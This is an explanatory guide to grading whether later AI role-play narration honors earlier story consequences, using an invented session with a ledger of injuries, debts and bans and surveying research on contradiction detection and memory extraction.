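# Grading whether later role-play narration honors earlier consequences

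## What is being graded

Role-play with a language model is a form of interactive fiction. A player writes what one character does, the model writes what happens next, and they continue taking turns for as long as the player likes. The model is called the narrator. *Elsewise* (2026), a paper on an authoring tool for such stories, describes the usual division of labor. The model acts as game master, as a human does in *Dungeons & Dragons*, and writes the narration and the speech and actions of every character except the protagonist, whom the player controls. A session is one continuous role-play between a player and a narrator, made up of numbered turns.

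The player proposes an action, and the narrator decides what happens. If she writes "I leap across the gap", the narrator may have her character land, fall or lose her nerve at the edge. In the formal model of *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026), the player's input never changes the story world directly. A separate component turns it into a sequence of changes and applies them. Ordinary role-play has no such component, so something becomes true in the story only when the narrator writes it. Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, say this is the case for nearly every system in use or under study.

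A consequence is a lasting change in the story world caused by an earlier event. A thunderstorm that only soaks the travelers has no consequence in this sense, but one that washes away a bridge does. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of storytelling systems, gives a promise, an injury and a transfer of knowledge as examples of events that can constrain the story many steps later. Much of what a consequence implies is never written down. Once a character has gone blind, for example, the story doesn't need to say that she can't read a letter. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a study of plot holes, similarly notes that finding contradictions in general often takes common sense and knowledge of the world as well as the statements in the text.

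### How a fluent story drops a consequence

A language model writes each turn from the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Long sessions outgrow the window or become so expensive that the system's designers trim them. *CriticaLLM* (2026), a system that runs tabletop games, puts only the last three phases of play and a plot summary in the narrator's prompt. It also reloads an event's text when a player comes near the event's map square. This would work for a collapsed tunnel, but a character's lost hand isn't tied to a square, so the summary would have to include it.

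Earlier consequences can be lost when a model relies on summaries to remember a story. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model rewrites a summary after every chapter and sees only that summary when it writes the next. Because the model chooses what to keep at each rewrite, details that looked minor disappear before a later chapter needs them, and exact facts can change unnoticed between versions. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a survey of game characters run by language models, reports the same problem in every paper that tries to carry memory across turns: context windows fill, summaries lose detail, and the characters eventually contradict themselves.

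Chen and colleagues kept the whole history in the context window in every condition they tested and still found contradictions, many of them late. Among the strongest models, a 10-step test would have missed 56.1 percent of the contradictions that had appeared by step 20. The best of these models, GPT-5.6-sol, scored 99.0 out of 100 for consistency, so outright contradiction may be getting rare at that length. But the test does not count missing information as inconsistency. A story would pass if nobody mentioned the lost hand again and the character never did anything that needs two hands.

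None of this has to show in the prose itself. Huang and colleagues report that in their own system, a character's missing finger moved between the left hand and the right over a 24-turn session. The system keeps a structured record of its world, but the record did not track details this fine. A sentence that says the finger is missing from the man's left hand reads well on its own and is a mistake only if an earlier sentence said it was missing from his right.

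### What a general rating measures

The common way to evaluate a session is to have people or another language model rate it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, use eleven dimensions, including coherence, engagement, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. These are reasonable things to measure, and the researchers found that models that write fluent stories can still give users a poor experience. Human participants and model raters also ranked the same two narrators highest, though they disagreed about the middle of the ranking. But none of the dimensions measures whether a particular event still matters sixty turns later. A player's sense of having made a difference doesn't measure this either. In a survey in *CriticaLLM*, nine experienced players rated the impact of their choices, but a player could give a high rating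 even if the narrator had dropped one of those choices.

Some rubrics come closer. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) rates long-term memory on a five-point scale. A session scores 1 if the model forgets a central identity, name, relationship or event within five turns, and 3 if it retains the major information but misses a non-critical detail from far back. Forgetting a central event after sixty turns fits neither description. *DynSess* (2026) rates "contextual coherence" and instructs raters to start from 3 points out of 5 and be highly sensitive to forgotten details. Both scales give the session a single score, which doesn't show which event was forgotten or how many times it should have come up.

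There is also evidence that such numbers barely change when a story becomes inconsistent. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of nearly identical short stories. In one story of each pair, an earlier passage clashed with a later sentence, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. Six language models rated every story for coherence on a seven-point scale, under 30 variations of the prompt. For four of the six, the coherent version averaged less than one point higher, and the largest gap for any model was 1.66 points. Quality ratings differed even less, by at most 0.39 points. The paper cites earlier experiments which found that people notice such inconsistencies as they read.

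A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations at the clashing sentence could tell the two versions apart about 80 percent of the time, but little of this information affected the ratings. The models also responded more weakly when a character violated a trait that the story had given her than when an event violated the setting. The trait violation is much more similar to a dropped consequence, since in both cases only the story establishes the fact being violated. All six were open models from 2024 and 2025, some of them small. A current model might well do better, though these stories were short and had only one planted clash each.

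Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, with a rolling summary as its memory. They used one judging model to score both the quality of the writing and the contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words.

| Target length (words) | Writing quality (out of 10) | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.95 | 9.2 |
| 20,000 | 8.99 | 10.9 |
| 50,000 | 9.03 | 11.5 |
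| 100,000 | 8.96 | 11.8 |

Contradictions rose by more than a quarter, while the quality score did not change. Only the trend deserves much trust. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark Wan and Chen adapted, reported fewer than four errors per 10,000 words for every system, but it used a different judging model and different writing systems. Also, a model wrote these stories alone, without input from a player.

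One approach is to score richness and consistency separately, as Chen and colleagues do. A development that contradicts the established story still earns credit for richness and loses it only for consistency. In their test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on richness and GPT-5.6-sol on consistency, a difference that a blended score would have hidden. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, start from a similar worry, that two transcripts can appeal equally to readers while only one stays consistent with its own facts.

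### The terms

To grade consequences one by one, a grader checks the later narration against a ledger, which is a dated list of established consequences. An opportunity is a later passage in which a ledger entry that still holds ought to make a visible difference. A passage in which someone hands the blind character a letter is an opportunity, but one in which she sleeps while two other people talk about the harvest probably isn't. The narration honors the consequence if, at an opportunity, it shows the consequence or is shaped by it. For example, she might ask a friend to read the letter aloud, and the narration doesn't need to use the word "blind".

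Entries are dated in story time, the time that passes inside the fiction, rather than by turn count. A narrator may spend twenty turns on one dinner and then skip a month in half a sentence. A black eye should still be visible at the end of the dinner but healed by the end of the month.

A grader can be a person or a language model. In the second case it is a judge, and the judge is never the narrator of the session. Graders make mistakes of their own, so three measures describe how good they are:

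- Precision is the share of the errors a grader reports that are real.
- Recall is the share of the real errors that the grader finds. (The word does not refer here to the narrator's memory.)
- Specificity is the share of error-free passages that the grader correctly leaves unflagged.

Suppose a grader reads 100 passages, 10 of which contain an error. It flags 12, and 8 of those flags are right. Precision is 8/12, or 67 percent. Recall is 8/10, or 80 percent. The grader wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 sound passages, so specificity is 86/90, or about 96 percent. Specificity is high even though one in three flags is wrong, because sound passages far outnumber those with errors. A grader that never flagged anything would have a specificity of 100 percent and a recall of zero.

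### The example session

The session below is invented, so that every step of the grading can use the same material. It has 120 turns and about 60,000 words, and it covers 38 days of story time. The player's character is Ilse. By turn 50, the ledger has six entries.

| Entry | Turn | Story day | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 8 | 1 | Ilse loses her left hand. |
| E2 | 15 | 2 | She sprains an ankle. |
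| E3 | 22 | 3 | The ferryman Oren dies through her fault. |
| E4 | 30 | 5 | She owes 200 crowns, due on day 30. |
| E5 | 41 | 8 | The town of Harl bans her for arson. |
| E6 | 50 | 10 | Her companion Tam sees her betray a friend and distrusts her. |

The first fifty turns take ten days, and the remaining seventy take four weeks. During those weeks the narration tells of no new hand, no payment, no pardon from Harl and no reconciliation with Tam. It does contain these six passages:

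| Turn | Story day | What the narration tells |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | Ilse climbs a rope hand over hand. |
| 84 | 24 | She runs without pain. |
| 92 | 26 | She walks through Harl's main gate, and nobody remarks on it. |
| 101 | 31 | The due date of the debt has passed without a mention. |
| 110 | 35 | Tam jokes with her, and gives her one wary glance. |
| 118 | 38 | Oren's widow refuses her passage. |

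The shortest of the six gaps, between Harl's ban and the walk through its gate, is 51 turns, or roughly 25,000 words. The longest, between Oren's death and his widow's refusal, is 96 turns, or about 48,000 words. A narrator working from the last few turns and a summary would not have had the original event in view for any of these passages.

Each of the six could come from a well-told story, and a player enjoying the session might read past them all. Before reading further, it is worth checking them against the ledger and the calendar to decide which are errors and whether the errors are equally bad.

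## Building the ledger of established consequences

A ledger for a session like Ilse's starts empty and grows as the narrator tells the story. Whoever keeps it, a person or a program, has to choose which events to enter, write each one down, decide when it starts to bind the narrator, update it when the story changes it, and close it when the story ends it. Mistakes in the ledger carry over into the grades. If nobody enters the lost hand, for instance, a grader has no reason to object when Ilse climbs a rope at turn 70.

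### Choosing what enters

An event belongs in the ledger if it leaves a lasting change that a later passage could show or ignore. Ma and colleagues use a model to extract facts from each turn, and their instructions suit this step well. A new fact must hold at the end of the turn, have direct support in the narrator's text, be worth carrying forward, and not already be in the ledger. If a fact is doubtful, the model must leave it out. It also must not treat a process as an outcome, so if a healer has only started to set a bone, the model can't record the bone as healed.

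Their instructions also require each fact to be a single item. E3 breaks this rule by combining Oren's death with Ilse's blame for it, and later narration could reflect one but not the other. For example, his widow might mourn him but still be friendly when she sells Ilse a ferry ticket. The two facts can share an entry number as long as the grader checks them separately.

Adding nothing when in doubt keeps false entries out of the ledger, but it can miss changes that build up slowly. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system that simulates the worlds of novels, keeps weak evidence about a character in a separate hidden record until enough has accumulated to justify a change. A ledger can have a similar waiting list. A cool remark from Tam at turn 35 would go on that list, and the betrayal he sees at turn 50 would move it into the ledger as E6.

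The person keeping the ledger shouldn't read ahead, because the later text is what the grader is checking. Someone who had already read about the rope might decide that the injury at turn 8 was never so serious. Zong and colleagues did use later scenes when they prepared their data from 57 books. If an idle student reflects on a failure, for example, a later scene of steady work confirms that he really changed. That is reasonable with a finished novel, where the later text isn't being tested.

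### Writing the entry

An entry needs enough detail for a second person to apply it without asking the first. Here are E1 and E4 in full.

| Field | E1 | E4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation and turn | "The chain took her left hand off at the wrist." (turn 8) | "She signed for 200 crowns, to be repaid by day 30." (turn 30) |
| Who or what is affected | Ilse's body | Ilse and the moneylender |
| Severity | High | Medium |
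| Story date | Day 1 | Day 5 |
| Expected duration | Permanent | Until she settles it |
| What would end it | A narrated restoration of the hand | Repayment, or the lender cancels the debt |
| Where it should show | Climbing, rowing, tying knots, two-handed weapons, first meetings with strangers | Large purchases, meetings with the lender, day 30 and after |

The quotation keeps the entry from being reworded. A summary might turn the first event into "Ilse hurts her hand", which would allow the hand to heal later. The keeper should also record the consequence's severity and the conditions for ending it when writing the entry. A grader who fills these in later, after seeing an apparent error, can easily make the entry milder or invent an excuse for the narrator.

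The last field lists the kinds of scene in which the consequence should matter. The list can't be complete, but without it a grader would mostly notice passages that mention the hand and overlook those that should mention it but don't.

### Narration and characters' claims

In ordinary role-play, something becomes true when the narrator describes it. A character's statement is weaker evidence, because the character may be lying, guessing or out of date. Suppose a beggar tells Ilse on day 25 that Harl has lifted its ban. The ledger can include the fact that she heard this, but E5 stays open. The beggar's claim would explain why she goes to the gate, but not why the guards let her in. The player's input is also only a claim until the narrator confirms it.

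Some speech does establish a fact. If the magistrate of Harl tells Ilse that she is banned, his statement creates the ban, but the same words from a drunk in the street would not. "I don't trust you" is good evidence for E6 only if Tam says it. An extractor therefore has to identify the speaker, which models can get wrong.

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two-turn dialogues. A model received both turns and the first speaker's name, then divided its confidence among four candidates for the second speaker (five in one part of the test), each with a written profile. The test drew 26,208 dialogues from English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays and 699 from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at levels from child to expert.

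The researchers made the test hard on purpose. For the fiction, they chose wrong candidates whose profiles closely resembled the right one's. They dropped replies shorter than 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and all cases where the model Qwen-max was more than 50 percent confident in the right answer. This left 28,565 of more than 110,000 cases.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the speaker in 68.8 percent of cases, and GPT-4o in 40.9 percent. Guessing among the four candidates would give 25 percent. Twenty undergraduates and doctoral students answered 50 questions each and got 90.8 percent right. They were tested on questions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered wrongly with high confidence, so the human and model scores come from different samples and the size of the gap is uncertain.

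In one example, Harry Potter wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand him, and an unnamed speaker replies, addressing Harry by name. The speaker is Ron. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75 percent and Ron 10 percent, on the grounds that the tone was too measured for Ron. The answer key may also contain mistakes. In a worked example from *A Storm of Swords*, the candidate list marks Tywin Lannister as correct, but the researchers' analysis supports Tyrion.

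These results come from 2025 models on short, difficult excerpts, and a whole text gives a program much more context. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports 94.5 percent accuracy on 22 English novels for a specialized model that attributes many quotations together in one long passage. A session transcript is closer to this case, since the narrator usually writes who is speaking. An extractor should receive each line of dialogue with the surrounding narration, and an entry that depends on speech should name the speaker.

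### When the entry binds

An entry takes effect when the event that caused it ends. *FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a system that looks for contradictions in story outlines, gives every fact a start and an end on a timeline. E1 starts at the end of turn 8, so a description of Ilse using both hands earlier in that turn is not an error. If she uses both hands in a turn 60 flashback to her childhood, that is not an error either, and the grader can tell from the story date in the entry.

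Some entries need limits as well as a start day. E4 holds from day 5, when Ilse takes the money, but the lender has little reason to chase her before day 30. E5 applies only in Harl, and only to people who have heard of the ban. A guard at the main gate should know about it by day 26, but an innkeeper in a distant village may not. E6 concerns what Tam saw, so a stranger who is friendly to Ilse doesn't conflict with it. The keeper should write these limits into the entry, because otherwise a grader may mark a friendly welcome as a mistake.

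### Three sources of entries

A test designer can write entries before play begins. Ma and colleagues prepared 100 story worlds from film synopses, with an average of 16.6 starting facts each. Some facts are negative, such as that a character doesn't yet know who the villain is. The facts leave out anything the player's character couldn't know at the start. Experts reviewed every world during preparation. Three experts later looked for remaining ambiguities and flagged seven of the 100 worlds, none of which was flagged by more than one expert.

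Prepared entries make narrators' grades comparable because every narrator faces the same ones. A designer could plan for Ilse to lose a hand and borrow money, but could hardly foresee that a player would set fire to something in Harl.

A model can find these unplanned consequences by reading each turn and extracting entries as play goes on. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured how well memory systems do similar work on long conversations between simulated users and an assistant. Of the five systems whose stored entries the researchers could inspect, four found fewer than 60 percent of the facts they should have, and the accuracy of the entries was below 62 percent for all five. Updating went worse, with five of the six systems tested missing more than half of the updates, mainly because they had never stored the older fact. In one example, a user says that a new fascination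 with parrots has made her reconsider her dislike of them, but the system records that she dislikes parrots.

The exception in both cases was MemOS, which found 74 percent of the facts in the shorter conversations and 82 percent in the longer ones. But it also stored more than half of the false details that the assistant had mentioned and the user had never confirmed. This suggests that an extractor that finds more real consequences may also record more false ones.

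The results may not carry over directly to role-play. The conversations were different, GPT-4o did the scoring, and some of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS. For most systems, scores rose considerably when the researchers weighted facts by importance and gave half credit for partial matches. An extractor may therefore be more likely to catch a major injury, such as a lost hand, than a minor one, such as a sprained ankle.

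The third source is a game engine that stores the state of the world. In *Orchestrated Reality*, Huang and colleagues describe a framework, still in progress, that keeps each town, character and quest in a file with named fields. Every turn goes through four steps, which they illustrate with a player walking into a tavern.

1. **Plan.** The program collects the part of the world that matters for this turn. Here it is the player's location and two nearby characters, a barkeep and a guard.
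2. **Diff.** A model writes the narration together with a list of proposed changes. The list has one item, which moves the player from the town square to the tavern.
3. **Validate.** The program checks that each change has the right format, that this actor may make it, and that the rules of the game allow it. Anyone may enter a public tavern, so the change passes.
4. **Apply.** The program saves all valid changes at once, computes a fingerprint of the new state and adds the event to a log.

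The log is almost a finished ledger, since it records the turn, who acted and what changed. However, the program validates only the list of changes, not the prose the player reads. The missing finger mentioned earlier could switch hands because the schema (the set of fields the files may contain) had no place for it. Huang and colleagues suggest either a richer schema or a separate check on the narration.

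The same weakness could lose E1. At turn 8 the model might narrate the loss of Ilse's hand but include only a drop in her health in its list of changes, and the engine would then store her as injured but still having both hands. Zong and colleagues avoid fixed fields by letting a model decide what to track in each book, but the ledger then depends on that model's judgment again.

Huang and colleagues also ran a pilot comparing a single model without the engine, the same model with the stored state in its prompt, and the full system. They tried at most three scenes of a few turns each, and the scores, assigned by a language model, varied so much that they report no effect size. They also admit that their measure of memory did not distinguish remembering a fact from merely not contradicting it. To separate the two, a test needs scenes in which the hand ought to matter, as listed in the last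 field of the entry.

The three sources work well together. A designer can plant a few consequences that every narrator must handle, an extractor can propose the unplanned ones, and an engine's log, if there is one, can supply dates and possessions. Every consequence should be recorded in the same format, with a quotation from the narration.

### How an update can hide a reversal

A ledger has to change during play, because people heal, pay their debts and make peace. But an update can also record the narrator's mistake as fact. If an extractor updates Ilse's ledger after each turn and a checker then compares the turn with the updated ledger, the checker can miss a mistake because the extractor has already changed the ledger to match it.

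| Step | What happens at turn 70 |
|---|---|
| Narration | Ilse climbs a rope hand over hand. |
| Extraction | The extractor records "Ilse has two hands". |
| Update | The new fact conflicts with E1, so the extractor removes E1 as out of date. |
| Check | The checker finds two hands in both the narration and the ledger, and passes the turn. |

From then on, the checker also accepts every passage in which Ilse uses both hands. If the narration later reflects the injury by having her struggle with a knot, the checker may flag that correct passage. The session could end with a good score and one false alarm.

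The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes the general problem that systems rely on stored memory without validating it and that updates can wrongly change or delete its contents.

In *FACTTRACK*, whether a contradiction is caught can depend on how the extractor classifies a fact. The system divides each event into facts that hold before it and facts that hold after it. It checks the "before" facts against what the story has already established and reports any contradiction, while an "after" fact replaces any older fact that conflicts with it. Replacement is correct when Eva is in the store and then leaves. If the extractor lists two hands as true before the climb, the system reports the conflict with E1, but if it lists them as true only afterwards, the system ends E1 at turn 70 without reporting a conflict.

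The simplest protection is to check each new turn against the ledger as it stood when the turn began, and hold any proposed changes until the check is done. Ma and colleagues work in this order, and they keep negated facts on record after removing them from the active ledger. But the check will sometimes miss a conflict, and the false update then enters the ledger and affects all later checks.

For this reason, a change that ends or weakens an entry should also require a narrated cause, with its own quotation. The rope passage presupposes that Ilse has a second hand but includes no explanation of how she got it back. A healer regrowing the hand would be a cause, and the extractor can use the entry's list of possible endings as a guide to what to look for. The list shouldn't be exclusive, since a consequence may end in a way that nobody expected. If the text contains no cause, the entry stays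 open and the passage goes to the grader.

Some causes change an entry without ending it. If a smith fits Ilse with an iron hook, she can climb somewhat better but still can't play the flute. The keeper then adds a dated line to E1 and leaves the original quotation in place.

### Closing and auditing entries

When a consequence ends in the story, the keeper marks its entry closed, adds the turn, the story date and the quotation that ended it, and keeps the entry in the ledger. Suppose Ilse had paid her debt on day 28. The lender would no longer have a reason to pursue her, but she would still have borrowed the money, so a later line saying she had never owed anyone money would contradict E4. Keeping closed entries also lets the keeper reopen one closed by mistake.

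Time alone closes only entries with a limited expected duration, such as a sprain. An unpaid debt such as E4 stays open and becomes more pressing when day 30 passes, so a program that deletes entries on their due dates would remove it too early.

A person should then audit the ledger for false and missing entries. To find false entries, the auditor compares each entry with its quotation and the surrounding turns, which takes a few minutes with only six entries. Missing entries are harder to find because the auditor has to read turns from the transcript and write down their consequences before looking at what the extractor recorded.

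Checking a random sample of turns won't reliably find a consequence missing from a single session's ledger. If the auditor reads 12 of 120 turns, the chance of reading the one in which the missing consequence arose is one in ten. Over many sessions, though, such samples give a fair estimate of how often the extractor misses something. This checking is slow. For *HaluMem*, eight annotators spent ten days checking material from 700 chat sessions. They found only 95.7 percent of it correct, even though the researchers had generated the conversations from the same facts the annotators were checking.

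An auditor with little time should start with the turns where the extractor closed or weakened an entry. There are usually few of them, and any hidden reversal will be among them. In Ilse's session, the narration describes no new hand, payment, pardon or reconciliation, so any closure of E1, E4, E5 or E6 is wrong.

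## Telling omissions, reversals and legitimate changes apart

A passage can differ from the ledger without being a mistake. Ilse's ankle has had time to heal by day 24, and if a healer had given her a new hand at turn 60, she could climb a rope. Graders who decide such cases by intuition will often disagree, so it helps to give them a fixed series of questions.

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used a flowchart for a similar task. Annotators read invented backstories for characters from 13 books and decided whether each one fit the book. They looked first for a contradiction with some detail, then for a clash with the plot or the character's motives, and then for a clash with the book's tone. Only if they found none of these did they ask whether the backstory filled in something important. After training, they reached a kappa of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and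 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Six questions

The grader takes one ledger entry and one passage at a time, and uses the ledger as it stood when the turn began.

1. Does the entry still hold on this date, in this place and for these people? If the story has already ended it, there is nothing to grade. If it has run its natural course, the verdict is plausible fading.
2. Is this passage an opportunity? If the consequence would make no visible difference here, the grader moves on.
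3. Is the consequence visible? At the expected strength, the narration honors it. If it is weaker, the grader compares the weakening with the story time that has passed and chooses between plausible and premature fading.
4. Does the narration deny the consequence? If it neither shows nor denies it, the verdict is omission.
5. If the narration denies it, does the story give a cause, and does that cause obey the rules of its world? If so, the verdict is explained change. Otherwise it is reversal.
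6. Before recording any error, did the player ask for the change outside the fiction? If so, the grader sets the passage aside.

The grader should ask the fourth question even after answering yes to the third. A narrator might mention Ilse's stump in one sentence and have her clap in the next. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026), a study that grades answers to practical requests, gives an answer zero on any requirement it contradicts, even if the right content also appears. By the same rule, the clapping is a reversal even though the narrator mentioned the stump.

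Denial needs a strict test, such as the one in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. A statement is a continuity error if everything else true in the story, together with what readers know about the world, implies that the statement is false. The rest of Ilse's story establishes that she has one hand, and readers know that climbing hand over hand takes two, so the climb denies E1 even though the narration never mentions the injury. The walk through Harl's gate doesn't meet this test. The ban makes the scene unlikely, but a banned woman might get past inattentive guards.

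The sixth question is about requests a player makes out of character, such as "Can we say I kept the hand?" If the narrator agrees, the player and narrator have changed the story together, and the keeper adds a dated note to the ledger. An action inside the fiction, such as "I climb the rope hand over hand", is not such a request, because the narrator still decides how it turns out.

### The verdicts on Ilse's session

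Nothing in the session suggests that the player asked for any of these changes. The other five questions give the following verdicts.

| Entry | Later passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, lost hand | Turn 70: she climbs hand over hand | Reversal | The climb takes two hands, and the story gives no cause. |
| E2, sprained ankle | Turn 84: she runs without pain | Plausible fading | The sprain has had 22 days to heal. |
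| E5, ban from Harl | Turn 92: she walks through the gate | Omission | Nobody reacts, but nothing rules out the ban. |
| E4, debt | Turn 101: the due date has passed | Omission | The debt is due and has no effect. |
| E6, Tam's distrust | Turn 110: he jokes, with one wary glance | Premature fading | The distrust is visible but weak, and nobody has made peace. |
| E3, Oren's death | Turn 118: his widow refuses passage | Honored | The death and the blame both shape the scene. |

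The keeper wrote "day 30 and after" into E4 when Ilse signed for the money, so the grader doesn't have to guess when the debt should start to matter. It should matter by turn 101, even though it is only one day overdue and a patient lender might wait a week. The narrator could easily have honored this consequence by having Ilse count her coins that morning or leave town a day early.

E6 is the least certain verdict, because a grader who thinks of Tam as easygoing might find the joke plausible after 25 days. The severity and expected duration that the keeper recorded at turn 50 should settle this.

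The verdict on E3 depends on why the widow turned Ilse away. If she did so because the boat was full, the refusal would reflect neither the death nor the blame.

### Hard cases

A grader who has just read the ledger can start to expect every consequence in every scene. Roy's rules for silence help correct this. An answer fails a requirement if it leaves out something the requirement says must be present. It meets a prohibition by staying within the limit, even if it never mentions it, and meets a conditional safeguard by taking a safe route.

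Ledger entries differ in the same way. The lost hand mostly rules things out, so the narration doesn't need to mention it while Ilse walks and talks. A due date calls for some event or thought, so silence about it is an omission. The ban matters only if she goes to Harl. Roy gives credit for staying within a limit, but a session grader should give no verdict in that case. Otherwise every scene that didn't involve the hand would count as honored, and the score would rise with the length of the session.

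A deliberate twist can look like a reversal at first. Suppose Oren walks into a tavern alive at turn 115, and the narration explains at turn 119 that he swam ashore downstream. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no check for contradictions can't distinguish surprise endings and delayed information from errors. A grader can mark the tavern scene as a provisional reversal and return to it at the end of the session. If the explanation fits what the story has already established, the grader changes the verdict to "explained change." If the narrator invented the swim only after the player complained, the original verdict should stand, with a note that the narrator repaired the mistake.

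The explanation has to be in the text. In trial runs, Yu and colleagues found that annotators explained away clear contradictions by imagining unseen events, so they introduced a rule against this. A grader could likewise easily imagine a hood over Ilse's face at Harl's gate, or a guard asleep at his post, but the narration describes neither.

Characters can also lie or be mistaken. Yu and colleagues told annotators to treat what a character says as fact unless the book later reveals it as deception, because otherwise they could dismiss any contradiction as a lie. That rule is too strong for a ledger, since a beggar's rumor would then lift the ban on Ilse. But a grader can still prevent easy dismissals by requiring evidence that the speaker is lying or mistaken. If a stranger in a dark inn tells Ilse to keep both hands on the table, the darkness explains his mistake. If Tam says it after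 seeing her stump, the line is a reversal unless the scene gives him a reason, such as hiding her injury from an enemy. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, language models often mistook a bluff or false kindness for a continuity error, while human readers rarely made reasoning mistakes of this kind.

The last hard case is a cure that the story explains but that comes at a suspiciously convenient moment. A wandering saint regrows Ilse's hand at turn 69, and she climbs the rope at turn 70. If saints in this world can do that, the verdict is explained change, even if the player finds it unsatisfying. *Finding Flawed Fictions* likewise distinguishes convenient coincidences, or "cheap plot tricks", from plot holes. The grader can add a note that the cure was convenient. One such note means little, but repeated notes will show when a narrator avoids lasting consequences by explaining away every injury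 with a new cure, even if it never contradicts itself.

Whether the saint is allowed depends on the world's rules. Yu and colleagues describe a backstory in which a hermit teaches magical speed to a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. It contradicts no particular event, but the novel is largely realistic and shows no general using magic, so the backstory counts as a contradiction. A saint who appeared in an otherwise realistic session would also contradict its world, and the new hand would be a reversal. Graders can also be too strict, as the models in *Finding Flawed Fictions* were when they treated ordinary fairy-tale magic as a logical error. Writing the world's rules at the top of the ledger helps graders catch magic that doesn't belong and accept magic that does.

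### Why omissions and reversals need separate counts

A grader can prove a reversal with two quotations, one that establishes the fact and one that denies it. An omission has no second quotation, so the grader must first show that the passage gave the narrator an opportunity to reflect the fact. Graders will therefore usually find reversals and omissions at different rates, and a combined total mixes a fairly complete count of reversals with a count of omissions that may be incomplete. The total can also hide a difference between narrators. A narrator that never brings up old events will make few reversals and many omissions, while one that mentions them constantly may make many reversals and few omissions.

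Roy's study shows how a single count can mislead. Three language models answered 157 practical requests, each in English, in Bengali and in Bengali mixed with English terms. Rubrics written before any model ran listed 743 pieces of information that the answers had to contain. Of these, 348 were critical, meaning that omitting one would create a safety risk, defeat the task or seriously distort the decision or conclusion. A fourth model, GPT-5.4, scored the 1,413 answers and gave a reason whenever one fell short. An item could be omitted, incorrect, insufficient (present but not good enough for any credit) or partly met (good enough for half credit).

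In one task, a user's files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. In English, Qwen3.5-9B advises the user to disconnect from the internet and leave the files alone. In Bengali, it never mentions disconnecting, which is an omission. It also recommends removing any virus and running System Restore, which can destroy evidence the user should preserve. Counting only omissions would record one failure and miss the bad advice.

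The same thing happened across the whole study. The rate of critical omissions was 0.003 higher in Bengali than in English (95 percent confidence interval −0.014 to 0.015), which is no detectable difference. But average credit on critical items was 0.050 lower in Bengali, and the share of tasks answered completely was 9.3 percentage points lower. Both gaps came from the two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. GPT-6.1 Sol had neither. The combined figures for the two smaller models, out of 696 critical items in each language, are as follows.

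| Reason for lost credit | English | Bengali | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Incorrect | 17 | 31 | 14 |
| Insufficient | 45 | 66 | 21 |
| Partly met | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 78 | 136 | 58 |

Only 8 of the 58 additional failures were omissions. The other 50 involved content that was present but wrong or inadequate.

These results call for caution because omissions stayed at or below 3 percent for every model and language, which left little room for a difference to appear. A language model also assigned the labels. One reviewer later checked 81 of them without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with the model in 79 cases about whether the item was omitted, but the sample was not random.

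The low omission rates probably won't carry over to role-play either. Each of these models had the whole request in context, while a narrator at turn 92 may be working from a summary that no longer includes the ban. In a session, the errors a grader overlooks could therefore be omissions instead. Ilse's session has four errors: one reversal, two omissions and one premature fading. A grader who counted only contradictions would find only the reversal.

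### What people miss when they read freely

The obvious way to find these errors is to have people read the transcript carefully. Li and colleagues tested this approach when they evaluated ConStory-Checker, a program that uses a language model to search stories for contradictions. They had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each of five categories. Two professional web novelists studied the categories and worked through all the stories independently, with instructions to read each one in full. For each error they found, they recorded the two conflicting quotations, the category and a short explanation.

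The paper reports that the novelists found 171 of the 1,000 errors. ConStory-Checker found 550, with a precision of 0.884. The paper's results table gives a lower figure for the novelists, an average of 138.5 errors with a precision of 0.660. The 171 could be the better novelist's total or the number of errors that at least one of them found. ConStory-Checker found far more errors by either figure. The gap was widest for factual details such as a character's appearance, the category closest to a lost hand. The novelists found an average of 6.8 percent of these errors, and ConStory-Checker found 62.5 percent.

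The working conditions explain at least part of this. The novelists earned $1 a story and finished all 200 within two days. On the main benchmark, the model that wrote the stories averaged 5,424 words. If these stories were about as long, each novelist would have had to read about 540,000 words a day. At 250 words a minute, each day's reading would have taken 36 hours and paid less than $3 an hour. Either the stories were much shorter or the novelists skimmed.

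*Finding Flawed Fictions* gave its readers far better conditions. Nine English majors received $5 for each story, which averaged about 730 words and took around 15 minutes. They reached a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.84, and usually erred by overlooking a detail. Their recall isn't directly comparable to that in Li and colleagues' study, because it measures whether readers noticed that a story had any error, and each flawed story had one planted error rather than an average of five. Still, it suggests that people miss many errors even in short stories with enough time.

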